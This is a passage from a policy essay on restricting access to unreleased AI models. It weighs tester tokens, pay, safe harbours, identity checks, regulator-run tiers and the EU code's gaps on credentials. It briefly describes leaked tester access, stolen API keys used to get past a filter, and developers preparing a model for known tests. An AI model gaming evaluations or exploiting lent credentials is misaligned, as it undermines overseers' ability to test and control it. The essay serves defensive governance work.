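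OpenAI suspended every tester's access to Sora after the leak. If each tester has a separate token and mark, a laboratory can instead revoke access only for the tester it has identified. Another tester could restart the leak an hour later, so the laboratory could also lower everyone else's quota for a day while it investigates. Honest testers could then keep working, and a second demo would produce few clips.

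### Pay, criticism and legal protection

Since technology can't prevent a determined tester from sharing access, a laboratory also has to consider whether its testers will want to share it. The Sora artists objected to unpaid work and to OpenAI's control over what they could publish. Better terms might have made them less willing to share their credentials, although one protest is weak evidence of how testers in general would respond.

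Paying testers is the easier problem. For example, if a laboratory paid 300 testers $50 an hour for ten hours of assigned work each, it would spend $150,000, a millionth of the $150 billion valuation the protesters cited. Many testers were happy with free access and did not consider themselves workers, so a laboratory could pay for specific tasks, such as a written bug report, and leave everything else voluntary. The payment would have to be independent of what testers say about the model, or critics could reasonably accuse the laboratory of buying praise.

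The terms that some outside evaluators receive are a useful model for protecting testers' freedom to criticise. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It asks developers to include available reports from independent evaluators in the documents they send to the EU's AI Office, but leaves the evaluators in control of publication, subject to confidentiality. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Artists in a preview don't need all of these terms, but a laboratory could keep unreleased features confidential until launch and let testers publish their opinions and the model's failures, which would have answered one of the protesters' main complaints.

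The same code bars developers from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test prompts and results without the evaluator's express permission. This is sensible, because a developer that knows the test could prepare its model for it, but it also makes a shared credential harder to notice. The code also says evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A laboratory should therefore give evaluators its most secure credentials. It can also count their requests without reading them.

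Independent researchers also face a legal risk. Under a customer agreement like Azure's, they could lose their accounts or be sued for testing a filter in good faith. Developers could remove most of that risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and reporting. The promise should cover tests that researchers run with their own credentials, but not lending those credentials to the public, because otherwise anyone who gave the public access through a demo could claim to be doing research.

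People who see a serious problem also need somewhere to report it. In a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European code asked the AI Office to set up a whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication. A similar channel for testers might prevent some leaks by people who think the developer is ignoring a danger. It would have been less useful to the Sora artists, who mostly objected to how they were treated and wanted the public to hear about it.

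### The case for stricter identity checks, and the costs

The suspension of Fable 5 is the strongest argument for identity checks, because Anthropic could have kept the model online for Americans if it had been able to verify users' nationality. Checks would also have made it harder to farm Sora 2 codes or return after a ban.

Identity checks would have helped much less in other cases. OpenAI had invited the Sora artists and knew who they were, and Anthropic's contractor presumably knew its own staff. With an identity check, the laboratory knows whom to contact after a leak, and the check may deter some people from leaking, but a verified tester can forward other people's requests as easily as an anonymous one.

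Identity checks create a substantial privacy risk because prompts can be personal. Someone may use a video model to explore their sexuality, mock a politician or tell the story of an assault. If the laboratory has a copy of their passport, a data breach or a government demand could link those prompts to their legal name. An outside firm could check the documents and tell the laboratory only whether the person is eligible. This would lower the risk, but the firm would then hold sensitive data.

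Some honest applicants would fail the checks because they have no suitable documents or their documents don't match their current name. A check that wrongly rejected a hypothetical 2% of a million honest applicants would turn away 20,000 people. Losing them would also make the group of testers less varied and the test worse.

Identity checks also give the developer more power over its critics. Solaiman observes that large AI companies can punish dissent. A company that knows each user's legal name can do this more easily. Basdevant and colleagues list widespread scrutiny and independent risk assessment among the benefits of openness. Strict checks reduce both if researchers need the company's approval to begin.

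These drawbacks are too great for a video app that will soon be open to everyone. Making new members wait for their codes would have slowed resale without requiring anyone to show a passport. Identity checks are easier to justify for a model that can find serious flaws in a hospital's software, because the laboratory has a good reason to ask who is using it and most users are organisations that can identify themselves.

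### Access tiers run by regulators

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, rather than developers, control who may use which systems. Its lowest tier, for learning, allows anonymous use and downloadable weights. The middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and adds stricter controls as capability rises. The highest tier, for frontier models, limits access to vetted organisations and requires every use to be recorded.

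A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest rating determines the tier:

**T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)**

The highest rating sets the tier, so a system rated 1, 1, 3 and 2 would go in tier 3. If the ratings were averaged, three low ones could hide one serious danger. Developers already assign their own risk levels, and lawmakers can set thresholds, but the proposal recommends an independent body that checks both the evidence and the developer's stated purpose.

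Published rules would be an improvement on the unpublished customer list for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company would know in advance what it had to show. Rejected applicants would also need a way to appeal, or the regulator would have the same unchecked discretion that people now criticise in developers.

The proposal is weakest on credentials. It claims that every use of a tier 3 system would be traceable to an accountable party, but it doesn't discuss lent or stolen access. In the Azure case, the records led to the victims of the thefts. In the Mythos case, a list of approved customers would not have included the contractor's staff.

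The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of organisations a regulator approves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 200, the number Project Glasswing was approaching, it is about 87%. A regulator that wants a broad top tier should therefore set rules for credentials, such as bound tokens and a deadline for revocation, as well as rules for membership.

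The proposal also fits image and video models poorly. It defines AI systems as language models and the agents built on them. If regulators extended it to image generators, the capability scale would tend to put small models in the open tier, even though a small model such as Stable Diffusion can produce sexual images of real people. The safety scale would help somewhat, because a system with removable safeguards may have to move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. The proposal's list of high-consequence fields includes mass communication but not intimate images.

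According to the proposal, restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, and a broad middle tier would manage this problem without removing it. By its own account, the proposal also will not stop weights from leaking or developers in some countries from publishing regardless. Even with those limits, the tiers make sense for language models with dangerous security skills. For image and video models, quick removal of abusive material and rules about particular harms would probably do more than tiers.

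### What the EU code says about credentials

The EU's code covers access credentials only in general terms, and its detailed rules mostly protect weights. But it recognises staged access as a safety measure, with examples such as limiting an API to vetted users and expanding access gradually in response to monitoring. A developer must also describe the limitations of its safety measures to the AI Office, so a company that relied on a list of approved users would have good reason to explain how those users might share access.

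The commitment on security lists unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the model as sources of risk. Developers must decide which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Read broadly, the commitment covers a stolen API key or a tester who opens a public demo.

The appendix with the specific measures is narrower. It calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and limits on which people and software can reach them. It also restricts account sharing and requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), but these are meant to keep intruders out of the developer's network. None of the measures deals specifically with a tester who lends a token, a customer who publishes a key, or a market in invite codes. The appendix does call for tools to detect suspicious activity and a team to respond to it, which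 could shorten a leak if the developer applied them to its API.

The code's rules on insiders have a similar gap. Under them, developers should check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who may get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. A vendor's worker who can only send prompts to an unreleased model does not clearly fall into either group. If the Mythos group stayed within a vendor's environment, as Anthropic's account suggests, the code's strongest protections may not have applied to their route.

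The code also applies to few companies. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the obligations behind this part, and gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as example models. A specialised video generator may well fall outside the code. Even a covered model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

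The code is voluntary, so developers can meet their legal duties in other ways. The underlying rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. The drafters recommended a review about every two years. The next review could fairly easily add credentials to the appendix, with separate tokens for testers and vendors, a limit on how long each token lasts, and a record of how quickly the developer revoked any leaked tokens.
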